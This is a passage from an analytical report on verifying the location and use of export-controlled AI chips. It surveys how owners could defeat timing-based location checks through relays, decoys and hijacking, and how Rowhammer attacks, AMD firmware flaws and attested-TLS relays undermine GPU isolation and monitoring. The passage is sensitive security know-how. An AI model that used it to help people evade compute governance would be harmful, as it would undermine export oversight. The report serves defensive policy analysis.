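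Added delay can do more harm to a system that estimates the chip's most likely position. Brass and Aarne cite a 2010 experiment in which attackers shifted a machine's apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection, just by slowing selected replies. The verifier can avoid this by accepting the chip only when the outer limits on its position exclude China.

AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) argues that deliberate slowing would be a red flag because it would produce a suspiciously broad range of possible locations. It probably would be for a chip that had answered in 3 ms for a year and then took 80 ms, but a chip that has been slow since installation has no baseline for comparison. The IAPS memo proposes that landmarks take about 20 measurements at a time, keep the fastest because noise can only add delay, and repeat this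 over hours or days before anyone is accused. This removes the effect of most temporary congestion, but not of a delay that the owner adds equally to every response.

### Decoys, relays and borrowed chips

A distance-bounding protocol is an exchange of timed messages that sets an upper bound on how far away the responding device, which cryptographers call the "prover", can be. Stefan Brands and David Chaum described such protocols in 1993, and cryptographers have since settled on names for four ways to cheat them.

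In **distance fraud**, a dishonest prover acts alone to appear closer than it is, typically by replying before the challenge arrives. The standard defence is to make each reply depend on something unpredictable. If the verifier sends random bits one at a time, a prover that replies early has to guess each one, and has about a one-in-a-million chance of guessing 20 in a row. A chip that signs a fresh random number can't reply before receiving it. Its owner can still try to make it reply sooner by using a faster route or a faster computation, which works if the verifier has allowed time for slower ones.

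**Mafia fraud** is a relay in which an attacker makes an honest but distant prover seem near. If the owner hasn't tampered with the GPU, the GPU is the honest prover and the owner is the attacker. A server in Kuala Lumpur receives the challenge, forwards it to the GPU in Shanghai and returns the GPU's valid signature. The relay can be detected only by its delay, because the detour adds at least 35 ms in fibre or 23 ms at the speed of light. The relay therefore fails if, and only if, the landmark times the signature.

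A test meant to time the GPU's responses could easily time the server's main processor, the CPU, instead. According to the IAPS memo, most GPUs can't run the protocol themselves, so the CPU communicates with the landmark on the GPU's behalf. Even an honest GPU therefore responds through a very short relay. In the memo's design, the chip authenticates itself and the landmarks then send a series of pings. Unless each response contains a new signature from the GPU, the pings only locate the CPU. The memo requires that the CPU be unable to copy the GPU's credentials or use them from a distance, but the owner of both machines could break the second condition. Newer products that package the CPU and GPU together would make them harder to separate.

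In **terrorist fraud**, the distant prover deliberately helps an accomplice near the verifier pass the test, but doesn't hand over its permanent key. A chip owner might manage this if the GPU uses its key only to open a secure connection. The connection then runs on temporary keys, and if the CPU holds them, the owner can share them with a decoy in Malaysia that answers all the timed messages. If the owner can predict the challenges, a decoy could also answer with replies that the real chip prepared earlier.

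An owner who has extracted the permanent key doesn't need any of this. A decoy in Kuala Lumpur that holds the key can sign each challenge there, and better timing doesn't help the verifier because the key really is in Kuala Lumpur. A later section covers how researchers have extracted keys from protected hardware.

**Distance hijacking** exploits an honest prover near the verifier. Suppose an owner keeps one legitimate GPU in Malaysia and has moved another to Shanghai. The Malaysian GPU does the timed part of the exchange, and the Shanghai GPU signs the record afterwards. Both devices work as designed, but the verifier wrongly places the Shanghai GPU in Malaysia. To prevent this, the timed replies have to identify the chip, or at least be impossible to produce without it.

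*BFT-PoLoc* (2024), by Sheng and colleagues, warns that traditional delay-based methods aim to reduce noise and are very vulnerable to people who deliberately break the protocol. It therefore adds signatures and hashes to ordinary network measurements. Its design also tolerates some dishonest landmarks, which are a kind of compromised verifier.

Spoofing is a bigger problem if the chip has to work out its own location, for instance to shut itself down outside Malaysia. An engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an owner who imitates Google's servers inside a private data centre, so that the chip calculates that it is 5 ms from Google. The landmarks must therefore prove their identity to the chip as well.

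GPS is not an easy alternative. Brass and Aarne cite researchers who faked GPS signals with about $200 of equipment, and the real signals often don't reach the inside of a data centre. O'Gara and colleagues suggest authenticated satellite signals, such as those of Europe's Galileo system, for sites close to a border. Authentication stops an owner from forging a signal, but the owner might still record or forward a genuine one from an antenna in the right country. Brass and Aarne raise the possibility of such replays even for encrypted systems.

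### What people have built and measured

Brass and Aarne thought a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. They expected to need several dozen landmarks at most, each costing $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. Avellar and Grunewald credit the same 2024 proposal with much higher figures: $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks, plus up to $1 million for firmware. Their range matches an IAPS estimate, reported in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, of 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 a year each. The estimates differ mainly in the number of landmarks and the cost of each. Even the highest is small next to the value of the chips, so cost doesn't look like a good reason to reject the idea.

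A working version exists for the H100. Transformer reports that the demonstration used servers from Google Cloud Run, which suggests that a regulator could rent landmarks instead of building them. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype "rudimentary". CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a page arguing for the bill, cites H100 prototypes as evidence that the technology works and says that the method can place a chip within about 50 miles. None of these accounts gives reply times, error rates or any attempt to fool the system, so the prototype is evidence that someone can make an H100 answer a landmark, and not much more. (Nvidia's own tool also estimates location from time delay, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*.)

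Alpay and Alpay did publish measurements. They rented a server with a B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, and timed it from a worldwide set of volunteer-hosted probes called RIPE Atlas. Of the 169 probes that got an answer, one was registered too far away for the sub-millisecond reply it reported. Its registered position was presumably wrong, and Alpay and Alpay's fitting method discarded the probe. The other 168 placed the server within 44 km of the claimed data centre. The nearest probe's round trip of 0.79 ms by itself gives the 79 km circle in the first row of the table. The measurements also ruled out all 11 false locations that Alpay and Alpay tried.

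They located a host in Sofia much less precisely, using a weaker method. It relied on a type of ping that networks treat as low priority. Only 30 of 48 reference points yielded a time, and the tightest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. They report that this rejected 9 of 11 decoy sites, but the eleven include Sofia itself, so 9 of 10 is the fairer score. The one false site that passed was Reykjavik. The result for a server with an older V100 GPU fell in between, with 167 probes placing it within 270 km of its declared site. Its nearest usable probe was farther away than the B200's, which seems to explain most of the difference between those two results.

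These results are good evidence that public landmarks can locate a cooperative server to within a metropolitan area or a region. The decoys on the Sofia list are distant places such as Sydney, Tokyo and New York, so the test is much more like distinguishing Malaysia from Shanghai than Malaysia from Singapore. The sample is also very small, and no host tried to cheat.

More seriously, the B200 itself was never timed. The probes contacted an open network port on the server, which the GPU doesn't answer. A separate program measured the GPU's fingerprint, and the certificate combines both records under one hash. The hash shows only that nobody altered the two records afterwards, not that they came from the same building. Alpay and Alpay argue that the fingerprint solves the problem of relays because a proxy can't reproduce it, but a server in Malaysia could answer the probes while a GPU in Shanghai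 ran the fingerprint program, which is effectively distance hijacking.

### Fingerprints and the clock

A fingerprint doesn't depend on a stored key that could be stolen. Alpay and Alpay's version measures how long each of the GPU's processing blocks takes to read from different regions of memory. On an RTX 5090 running at full load for six hours, the typical variation was 0.09 clock cycles, against an average reading of about 350. A simple classifier also correctly identified which of two GPUs had produced each of 358 sets of readings. But those two GPUs were different products, with 170 and 188 processing blocks. A smuggler's decoy would more likely be another chip of the same model, and the paper relies on earlier research for that case.

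Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, tested the harder case on 24 rented GPUs of one model, the H200. Their program makes a GPU's processing blocks race to read and increase a shared counter, and records the order in which they reach it. Small manufacturing differences make this order characteristic of each GPU. A number called a seed changes the delays and the choice of competing threads, so each seed produces a different fingerprint and the owner can't just replay an old one.

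Each GPU ran the program ten times with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. Tee and Happel used eight of every ten runs to register the GPU and kept two for testing. Matching a single test run to the closest registered fingerprint identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time. Using the better match from two test runs raised accuracy to 100% (95% confidence interval 98.5% to 100%).

That is impressive for a first attempt, but an error rate of 1.2% would mean about 120 wrong identifications each time a regulator checked 10,000 chips, and telling 10,000 chips apart is harder than telling 24 apart. The experiment also matched each fingerprint to one of the 24 registered GPUs, whereas a verifier facing a decoy has to decide whether the fingerprint came from *any* registered GPU, which requires a cut-off for how close a match must be. Tee and Happel acknowledge that they still have to test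 whether fingerprints survive transport, restarts and changes in temperature, all of which the Malaysian GPU would go through between registration at the factory and its first check.

Collecting seeds also takes time. Each run lasts about 2.9 seconds, so eight registration runs take about 23 seconds per seed. Using a different seed every day for five years would require nearly 12 hours of registration per chip before sale. Weekly checks would cut that to under two hours, which a manufacturer might tolerate.

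The bigger problem is what 2.9 seconds does to the distance formula. Left in the round-trip time, it adds 290,000 km to the radius, about three-quarters of the way to the Moon. The verifier has no choice but to subtract the expected computing time, and any error in that expectation becomes distance that the owner can exploit:

$$\text{hidden distance} = \frac{v \times \text{unexplained time}}{2}$$

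Tee and Happel don't report how much the run time varies. If it varies by 1%, that leaves 29 ms unexplained, enough to hide a distance of about 2,900 km at fibre speed or 4,350 km at light speed. A relay to Shanghai over fibre needs at least 35 ms, so a variation of 1.2% would be enough to hide it. To limit the hidden distance to 100 km, the verifier would have to predict the run time to within one part in 2,900.

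An owner could also make the computation faster. Tee and Happel name overclocking, running a chip above its rated speed, as a threat. If run time is inversely proportional to clock speed, a 2% increase would save about 57 ms, more than the Shanghai relay needs. They also worry that someone might find a quicker way to run the function, or simulate the GPU well enough to do without it. They suggest developing many fingerprint functions, so that an owner who has beaten the known ones can't be sure of beating the next. That might deter a covert adversary, but every function would need the same precise timing. Alpay and Alpay's program, which takes about 2.5 seconds for a full measurement of a B200, has the same difficulty.

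Nobody has tried to defeat either fingerprint in a published test. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a plan for a more realistic test, in which a government-funded institute would choose the attacks without showing them to the company first and would publish failures as well as successes. The planned attacks include faked attestations and hidden network routes, and the system would have to detect GPUs moved without permission.

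For now, timing a signature from the chip's key looks better than timing a fingerprint, provided the key is still secret. A signature should also be far quicker, but how much quicker matters, and good figures are scarce. *Confidential compute attestation guide*, from the cloud company io.net, says that the whole GPU attestation script takes 45 to 60 seconds on its first run. Most of those steps, such as downloading the approved hashes and checking certificates, can happen outside the timed exchange. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, an online proposal, assumes without measurement that signing takes less than a millisecond.

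If the assumption is right, the verifier can leave the signing time in the total and accept a circle with a radius up to 100 km larger at fibre speed. The owner can't exploit this, because signing faster only reveals the chip's position more accurately. From Kuala Lumpur, a reply has to arrive within about 12.5 ms to exclude China at light speed, and one millisecond of signing is a small part of that. If the GPU's security processor took 20 ms, no honest chip could pass unless the verifier subtracted an allowance for signing, and an owner who signed in 10 ms could then hide the chip 1,000 km farther away at fibre speed.

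The same proposal pairs each signed exchange with an ordinary ping to account for congestion at that moment. This could reduce false alarms among honest owners, but the suspect's server answers the ping. If the verifier accepts a slow ping as an explanation for a slow signature, an owner running a relay can avoid detection by slowing down both.

On these numbers, the claim that timing can place a chip within 50 miles looks optimistic. At fibre speed, 50 miles (about 80 km) allows 0.8 ms for the entire round trip. Alpay and Alpay's nearest probe barely met that limit, and it did not have to wait for a signature. A millisecond of signing would increase the radius of the B200's circle from 79 km to 179 km. A circle of that size is still easily small enough to distinguish Kuala Lumpur from Shanghai, and also from Singapore if the landmark is close to the chip.

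## Laboratory attacks by a program running on the chip

The weakest of the four adversaries is a program running on the GPU, which might be a customer's job on a rented GPU or software that an employee downloaded. Such a program can take over the server while a timed signature still correctly places the GPU in Kuala Lumpur. The GPU and its driver should confine the program to its own data, but since 2025 researchers have broken out of that confinement on several Nvidia workstation cards using Rowhammer, a weakness in memory chips.

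### How a leaking cell breaks a barrier

A computer's working memory stores each bit as a charge in a tiny cell, with the cells packed tightly in rows. The charge leaks, so the memory has to refresh every row, which the GDDR6 memory on these cards does every 32 milliseconds. Each time a program reads a row, it slightly disturbs the neighbouring rows. If it reads the same row many thousands of times between refreshes, a cell in a neighbouring row can lose enough charge to flip its bit, so the program can change data without accessing it. Memory makers include a countermeasure that detects heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early, and much of the research has gone into evading it.

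Each program on a GPU has its own set of addresses, which a page table translates into physical locations in memory. A program can't reach another program's data because no entry in its table points there. But Nvidia's GPUs keep these tables in the same memory as users' data, so a flipped bit can make an entry point to the wrong place. If that place holds another page table, the program can write its own entries and then read or change anything in the GPU's memory.

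The attack may then spread to the server, because a GPU can also read and write the server's main memory. A hardware filter called an input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) limits which parts of that memory the GPU can reach. If the IOMMU is off, a program that controls the GPU's page tables can reach all of the server's main memory, including the operating system's record of which programs have administrator rights.

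### From 16 flips to 100,000

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, at the University of Toronto, reported the first such flips on a separate graphics card in *GPUHammer* (2025). They found an average of two flips per memory bank on an RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. The flips were enough to damage the accuracy of AI models, but not to take control of anything. Nvidia responded by advising customers to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. ECC stores extra bits with each block of data so the memory system can repair one flipped bit and detect two.

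In spring 2026, three teams demonstrated much more powerful attacks, all with ECC off. Two of the attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, gave a program full control of the host computer, but only if the IOMMU was off. It is off by default, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026).

The third attack, *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), worked with the IOMMU on. The attacking program first took control of the page tables on an A6000. It stole the secret key in 44 of 1,000 key exchanges that another program performed with an Nvidia cryptography library, and it could copy a language model's weights. It also replaced a single instruction in the Nvidia library that handles much of the arithmetic in AI models. This cut the accuracy of five image-recognition models from 57–80% to about 0.1%, while their running times changed by less than 7%.

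To take over the host, the program used the small area of main memory that the IOMMU must leave open for the GPU and its driver to communicate. The driver accepted data from this area without checking it. The team told Nvidia about the attack in November 2025, and Nvidia replied that it might update its Rowhammer notice.

The experiments don't support Saileshwar's claim, quoted in University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability*, that GPUBreach "affects every GPU user". All the real bit flips came from one model of card with ECC off, and the team had to simulate the flips when it tried the host takeover on two other cards.

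In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) found a way to concentrate the reads on the rows that cause bit flips while still evading the countermeasure. They tested four workstation cards from Nvidia's Ampere generation, which came before Hopper: the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. With ECC off, the attack caused between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte. It took over the host in about a minute on each card, compared with almost 22 hours on the A6000 using GPUHammer's method.

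| Attack | Flips per GB on an A6000, ECC off | What the program gained | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Damage to AI models | ECC off |
| GeForge | 18 | Control of the host | ECC and IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Other programs' data; control of the host | ECC off |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Control of the host | ECC and IOMMU off |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Control of the host | Possible with ECC and IOMMU on |

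The paper's headline figure of up to 23,500 times more flips than earlier attacks is a bit misleading, because it compares GPUThor on an A5000 with GPUHammer on an A6000, a much less vulnerable card. When both attacks ran on the same card, GPUThor still produced far more flips, with 143 times as many on the A5000 and about 2,600 times as many on the A6000.

An attacker needs only permission to run a program on the GPU. None of these papers estimates the cost of an attack, but three of the four cards used in GPUThor were ordinary cloud rentals.

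### What error correction still allows

The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reported that GPUThor takes over the host on all four cards with ECC on. The GPUThor paper shows this only for the A6000. The other three were in the cloud, where the provider didn't let the researchers turn ECC on.

With ECC on, the A6000 had 94 errors that the memory system detected but couldn't correct. It also had one triple flip that ECC miscorrected as a single flip, without any warning. The researchers attacked only four memory banks, about 1% of the card's memory, so finding one silent error is weak evidence of how many an attacker could find.

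The attack caused about one detected error an hour, and each one stopped every program on the GPU until somebody reset it. If each recovery takes roughly 20 minutes, the server loses nearly a quarter of its working time.

Both kinds of error can also give the program control of the host. A silent error allowed a takeover with the IOMMU on. After a detected error, the program has about 10 milliseconds before the GPU stops, which was long enough to take over the host when the IOMMU was off. Preparing the attack took around four days, and the final stage took less than two minutes.

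The researchers told Nvidia on 29 April 2026 and, at its request, kept the work private until 25 August. They planned to release their code on 15 November. Nvidia's notice recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together, choosing data-centre products where security matters more, and watching for memory errors and unexpected resets. OSG (2026), which supports shared computing for research, summarised the notice for its members and warned that a driver update alone doesn't fully fix the problem. Earlier in the year, Sims wrote in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that nobody had reported Rowhammer attacks outside the laboratory.

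### The chips that matter for export controls

The H100 and B200 use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of memory chips stacked inside the GPU's package. No published Rowhammer attack has worked on a data-centre GPU with HBM. Lin and colleagues tried GPUThor on an A30, a data-centre card with an older form of HBM, and found no bit flips. They also found none on the A10, L4 or L40, which are data-centre cards with GDDR6. According to The Next Web, Nvidia also reported no flips on cards with HBM2e, a later version of HBM.

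That is only slightly reassuring, because the Toronto tests covered one gigabyte per card and used access patterns developed for other cards. The A6000 also looked fairly safe when the best pattern then known produced 16 flips per gigabyte. Newer HBM has some error correction inside the memory chips. The researchers expect this to make flips harder to see, but not to rule out multiple flips.

According to NVIDIA's documentation, the A100, an older data-centre GPU with HBM, has features that can confine a memory error to the program it affects, so the other programs on the GPU keep running. The GPUThor paper argues that a silent triple flip would get past these features, because the A100's ECC is no stronger than the A6000's. Nobody has yet produced such a flip on an A100.

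### What the program gains, and what it doesn't

The program first breaks the isolation between tenants, on which every link that involves the host's software depends. If it then gains administrator rights on the host, it has the powers of the host-administrator adversary, including control of the data centre's end of the network path (link 6). It also controls the driver in link 5, unless the driver is inside a confidential virtual machine. GPUBreach lists the effect of confidential computing on its attack as unknown. These attacks produced bit flips only on cards that lack Nvidia's protected mode, so the experiments don't test that mode.

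Usage monitoring is probably the most exposed. Suppose the data centre near Kuala Lumpur runs a monitoring agent on each server to count every customer's GPU hours, so the operator can show BIS that no Chinese-owned customer has exceeded the limit. A customer who gains administrator rights can stop the agent or change its records. Keeping the count on the GPU wouldn't help much if the agent still reads it through the driver, because GPUBreach worked by forging messages from the GPU's management processor to the driver.

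The GPU's attestation report could remain valid during the attack. The report covers firmware measured at start-up, and GPUBreach sabotaged the AI models by changing library code already in memory. A verifier therefore can't treat a valid report as proof that the GPU is calculating correctly.

No program in these experiments extracted a GPU's device identity key. The keys that GPUBreach stole belonged to applications and were in ordinary GPU memory while in use. The identity key is in fuses that ordinary programs apparently can't reach. A program that takes over the host could request genuine reports from the GPU, as any administrator can, but it couldn't clone the chip or sign a false report. The certificate chain, the landmarks and the registry are also out of its reach.

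### A victim or an alibi

A regulator who finds usage records missing after a Rowhammer attack has to decide whether the operator was a victim. The regulator can treat an honest operator as an ally. Such an operator has lost control of its server and perhaps its customers' data, so it has good reason to preserve the logs, identify the tenant responsible and turn on every available defence.

A dishonest operator does not need Rowhammer to gain administrator access, because it already has that access and can falsify host records directly (the subject of the next section). But if records disappear or a GPU stops responding, the operator may want to blame a customer's program, perhaps one that it arranged to run. Petrie and Aarne expected a covert adversary to look for violations that it could pass off as accidents, and a published attack that any tenant could have carried out gives the operator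 a convenient excuse.

GPUThor can also make a working card look defective. The A6000 replaces damaged rows of memory with spares. Within 18 hours, nine uncorrectable errors in one bank led the card to flag itself as eligible for return. Lin and colleagues worry that customers could abuse this to get free replacements. An owner could also use the flag to support a claim that a card had failed, then remove the card from the registry and ship it elsewhere. Nobody has shown this on a chip under export control, but the possibility is another reason for inspectors to ask for the broken chips.

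The logs may not show who was responsible, because the operator controls them unless the server sends copies elsewhere as it writes them. It would be simpler to hold the operator responsible for missing records whatever the cause. That would penalise some operators who were genuine victims, but operators choose their customers and decide whether ECC and the IOMMU are on.

### Which defences help

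ECC is still worth using. It uses about 6% of the memory on these cards and slows them by up to 10%, but it stops the earlier attacks and lengthened GPUThor's attack on the A6000 from about a minute to four days. An alert operator might notice a surge of corrected errors in that time, although the error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

A patch can't stop memory cells from leaking, but it could make the resulting bit flips less useful to an attacker. The GPUBreach paper by Lin and colleagues suggests that Nvidia's driver keep page tables away from users' data and check everything it receives from the GPU. A fuller solution would need new hardware, such as memory that counts how often each row is used.

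Giving each tenant a separate machine protects tenants from one another, but it is expensive for companies that sell shared GPU time. It also doesn't protect the host, since the ECC-on takeover worked on a machine with only one user. This is a serious gap for governance, because the monitoring agent would still be on the same server as the tenant it monitors.

Measurement outside the host avoids that problem. A program on the GPU can't use these attacks to alter a separate power meter or network monitor, as long as the device keeps its own records and doesn't rely on the host for readings. But these measurements reveal less about what the program is doing, and a tenant can try to disguise its work. They are also much less useful against a hostile operator than against a hostile tenant, because the operator has physical access to the meter.

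## Laboratory attacks by the host's administrator

The administrator already runs the host, so unlike a hostile program, this adversary doesn't have to break into it. The administrator controls the operating system, the hypervisor, the network and the boot firmware (the code a server runs before its operating system starts). The administrator can also remotely replace firmware with an older version through the server's management controller, but doesn't open the case.

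TEEs exist to keep the host's administrator away from the data, so a vendor can't easily dismiss a successful attack by the administrator as out of scope, as AMD and Intel do with interposer attacks. If an administrator gets in using software alone, the vendor has usually made a mistake that it can patch, but BIS would have to rely on the administrator, who is the suspect, to install the patch.

### Fabricked

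In April 2026, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde at ETH Zurich disclosed a software-only attack on SEV-SNP, the technology behind AMD's confidential virtual machines. *FABRICKED* (2026) traces the attack to how AMD's server processors route data internally. These processors consist of several pieces of silicon joined by a network called Infinity Fabric, which sends each read or write to main memory or to a device.

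A small security processor, which runs only AMD's code, sets up the protection for confidential virtual machines by writing a table into main memory. The hardware later uses this table to keep the hypervisor out of each one. But the boot firmware, which the administrator controls, configures part of the routing for memory writes. The security processor didn't check that this configuration was locked, and its own writes to main memory followed routing rules meant for devices. Malicious firmware could therefore divert those writes away from the table while the security processor still reported a normal start.

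The team used this in two ways. In one, they switched on a debugging mode after a virtual machine had passed attestation, which let the hypervisor read and change the virtual machine's memory. Over 1,006 trials, this took an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds, and the virtual machine couldn't detect the failed attempts. In the other, they succeeded every time in giving an altered virtual machine an attestation report with the measurement of an approved one.

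The attack needed modified boot firmware and a few hundred lines of code, but no physical access. Schlüter and colleagues do not say how much it cost. They ran it on their own server and did not try it on a rented cloud machine, partly because bad firmware might have wrecked the machine.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, the researchers confirmed the Fabricked attack on Zen 5, AMD's newest generation of server processors. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) also lists firmware fixes for the two previous generations. AMD released the fixes for its main server processors between 26 November and 15 December 2025, and rated the flaw 5.9 out of 10 for severity. The researchers couldn't run the same analysis on Intel's processors because Intel doesn't publish how its processors check their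 routing, so the lack of a result is only weak evidence that Intel's processors are safe.

For the Malaysian GPU, Fabricked breaks link 5. The owner could run a monitoring program that undercounts GPU hours and send BIS a report with the approved program's measurement. The GPU's own key and report are unaffected, so a location check that times the GPU's signature would still work. The flaw is relevant to real AI servers because Gu and colleagues studied the H100 on a machine with processors from one of the series on AMD's list.

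### Requiring the fix

A verifier can require the Fabricked fix because the processor's attestation report includes a firmware version number. AMD publishes the lowest firmware version that includes the fix, such as 28 for its 9004 series and 5 for the newer 9005 series. The verifier rejects any report with a lower number.

This works only if an administrator can't reinstall the old firmware and claim to have the new one. AMD's defence is to give each version its own signing key. Each processor has a secret root seed, and the security processor hashes it repeatedly to produce a chain of values. In simplified form,

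$$s_{i-1} = H(s_i)$$

where *H* is a hash function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Firmware version 27 gets *s*₂₇ and derives its signing key from that. It can calculate *s*₂₆ and everything below, but not *s*₂₈. An administrator who goes back to version 27 can therefore sign as version 27 or older, but never as version 28. Fabricked falsifies the measurement of the virtual machine and leaves the version number alone, so a verifier that requires version 28 should reject the forgeries.

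If the verifier still accepts older versions, perhaps to accommodate owners who are slow to update, a dishonest owner will use one. An owner with hundreds of patched servers could keep a single unpatched one to produce false reports. To limit the damage, the verifier would have to record which processor belongs in which server and reject reports from the wrong processor.

The minimum version also keeps rising. A flaw that AMD fixed in December 2024 required at least version 23 on the 9004 series, and a year later Fabricked required 28. More flaws have followed. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026), from the same ETH Zurich laboratory, describes another way to attack the security processor, and *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues) describes an attack on a part of AMD's processors that handles program instructions. ETH Zurich's *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks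 (XCA)* warns that the routing inside these processors is too complex to test exhaustively.

A regulator may also learn of a flaw after the suspects do. The ETH Zurich team told AMD about Fabricked in August 2025, and AMD published its notice in April 2026, about four months after releasing the main fixes. Schlüter and colleagues point out that cloud providers have to learn of such a flaw before their customers do to install the patch, even though the providers may be the attackers.

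BIS could avoid depending on these announcements by requiring the latest firmware within, say, 60 days of its release, even if no one has explained what it fixes. That rule would have made the Fabricked fix mandatory by mid-February 2026, two months before the public knew about the attack. It would inconvenience honest owners, who have to wait for their server's manufacturer to pass on AMD's update and then restart their machines.

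### When the version number is false

An attacker who learns the root seed can calculate the key for every version and forge a report with whatever version number the verifier requires. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the seed from an AMD 7003-series (Milan) processor using only software. They first ran their own code on the security processor by exploiting a flaw that AMD had fixed in 2021. AMD had blocked reads of the fuses that hold the seed but had not properly blocked writes, which let the researchers work out the seed.

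AMD doesn't plan to act on the second step. When Shen and Qin reported it, AMD replied that an internal expert saw no need for action because the second step depends on the first. In *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), AMD describes the first step as a legacy attack that has not been possible on firmware released since 2021.

That is reasonable if the operator is honest and keeps the firmware up to date, but it doesn't help against an owner who deliberately reinstalls the old firmware. The processor's permanent boot code doesn't prevent this downgrade and can't be patched. After extracting the seed once, the owner can sign as that processor from any computer.

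BIS can't tell which processors have had their seeds extracted, so revoking individual certificates wouldn't solve this. It would have to reject every report from the 7003 series, including those from honest owners, or stop relying on such reports for claims about use. Even if all the servers in Malaysia have newer processors, their owner could buy one old server and forge reports with its seed, unless the verifier refuses the whole series or checks the processor against the registry.

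If the verifier runs inside the suspect's building, the administrator could block its query to Nvidia's revocation service for GPU certificates. A verifier that accepts certificates when it gets no answer would then accept a revoked one, so BIS should make the query from its own network.

### A genuine report from the wrong machine

A genuine report from a machine with current firmware may still not come from the machine at the other end of the connection. Suppose BIS collects usage records from a monitoring program in the Malaysian data centre over TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. In *attested* TLS, the server also sends an attestation report, which is meant to assure BIS that the connection ends inside a confidential virtual machine running the approved program.

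The owner could run the approved program on server A and an altered one on server B. BIS connects to B, which passes the request for a report to A and returns A's reply. The signature, firmware version and measurement are all correct, but they describe A, while the usage records come from B. A fresh random number in the request doesn't expose this, because A replies after receiving it. IETF's *RATS Security Considerations* (2026) distinguishes this relay from a replay, in which old evidence from the same machine is sent again.

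The usual defence is to include something from the connection in the report. AMD's processors, for instance, let the virtual machine fill in one field, which the hardware signs without interpreting it. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) analysed seven choices for this field, all used or proposed for reports that a server sends while the connection is still being set up. Four were single items: two kinds of random number from the client, the server's public key, and a value derived from the early part of the connection. The other three combined some of these. The team modelled each choice in ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical description of a protocol for attacks, and found that none stopped relays or reliably tied the report to the key that encrypts the data.

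Sardar (2026) warns in *Confidential Computing and Digital Sovereignty* that an attacker can relay a connection to anywhere in the world. Unlike location checks that time a chip's signature, an ordinary attested connection has no time limit tight enough to reveal the distance.

The relay attack assumes that the attacker has already obtained a secret key that the virtual machine uses for its side of the connection. The owner of server A isn't supposed to be able to read that key, so another failure must expose it first. Fabricked could do so, since it lets the administrator read the virtual machine's memory. Weak random numbers could too, and Sardar and colleagues cite a flaw that made some Zen 5 processors return insufficiently random values while signalling success. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* doesn't mention this assumption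 and makes the attack sound easier than it is.

Vendors have taken the result seriously. Cocos AI, which makes software for confidential computing, published an advisory in March 2026 on the flaw, which received a severity score of 7.5. Another company, Privasys, abandoned the vulnerable method in September. At that point Sardar and colleagues still considered two systems vulnerable: Meta's, which SC Media identifies as the one that processes WhatsApp messages with AI, and Contrast, from Edgeless Systems. OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks. (CVE-2026-100835)* (2026) suggests Edgeless has since fixed Contrast in version 1.16.0.

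Sardar and colleagues compare the score of 7.5 with Fabricked's 5.9 and conclude that attested connections are among the weakest parts of confidential computing. But the scores are a poor guide for a regulator, because the researchers' list gives no score for TEE.fail, an attack that AMD and Intel consider out of scope.

They recommend finishing the connection set-up before requesting a report, which must include something derived from a secret that only the two ends of this connection share. Server A doesn't share a secret with BIS, so its report wouldn't match. According to the IETF document, from April 2026, there is no known attack on this approach. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes keeping the report in the set-up phase and adding the server's fresh public value for the connection to it, after checking that the value belongs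 to a live connection inside the virtual machine. Sardar and colleagues argue that no design without a shared secret can stop relays, so this one depends heavily on that extra check.

Another proposal, *TEE Anchor* (2026), has the organisation that holds the machine vouch for it. This might be useful to a hospital that trusts a large cloud company. BIS, however, would be relying on the word of the organisation it was trying to check, unless a neutral company ran the data centre.

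### What the host can see of a protected GPU

Researchers have not published a comparable break of Nvidia's protected mode by an administrator. In the closest look so far, Gu and colleagues (2026) intercepted traffic between a confidential virtual machine and an H100. They found leaks but did not forge a GPU report or extract a key.

Gu and colleagues first tested the firewall that Nvidia puts between the host and the GPU's control registers, which are small storage locations that hold the chip's settings. A program read about 4.2 million positions. With protection off, 7.94% returned non-zero values, compared with only 1,042 positions, or 0.02%, with it on. Nvidia doesn't document what those 1,042 positions are for, and the researchers asked the company to explain why they need to stay visible.

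The contents of the driver's commands to the GPU were encrypted, but most of the information about how each command was handled was not. An administrator could follow the progress of commands and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop some of them. An administrator could also infer the size of large memory transfers from how long they took. Gu and colleagues recommended encrypting the exposed information and disguising the timing, and reported their findings to Nvidia. They couldn't assess the path that ordinary GPU programs use, because Nvidia keeps that software closed-source.

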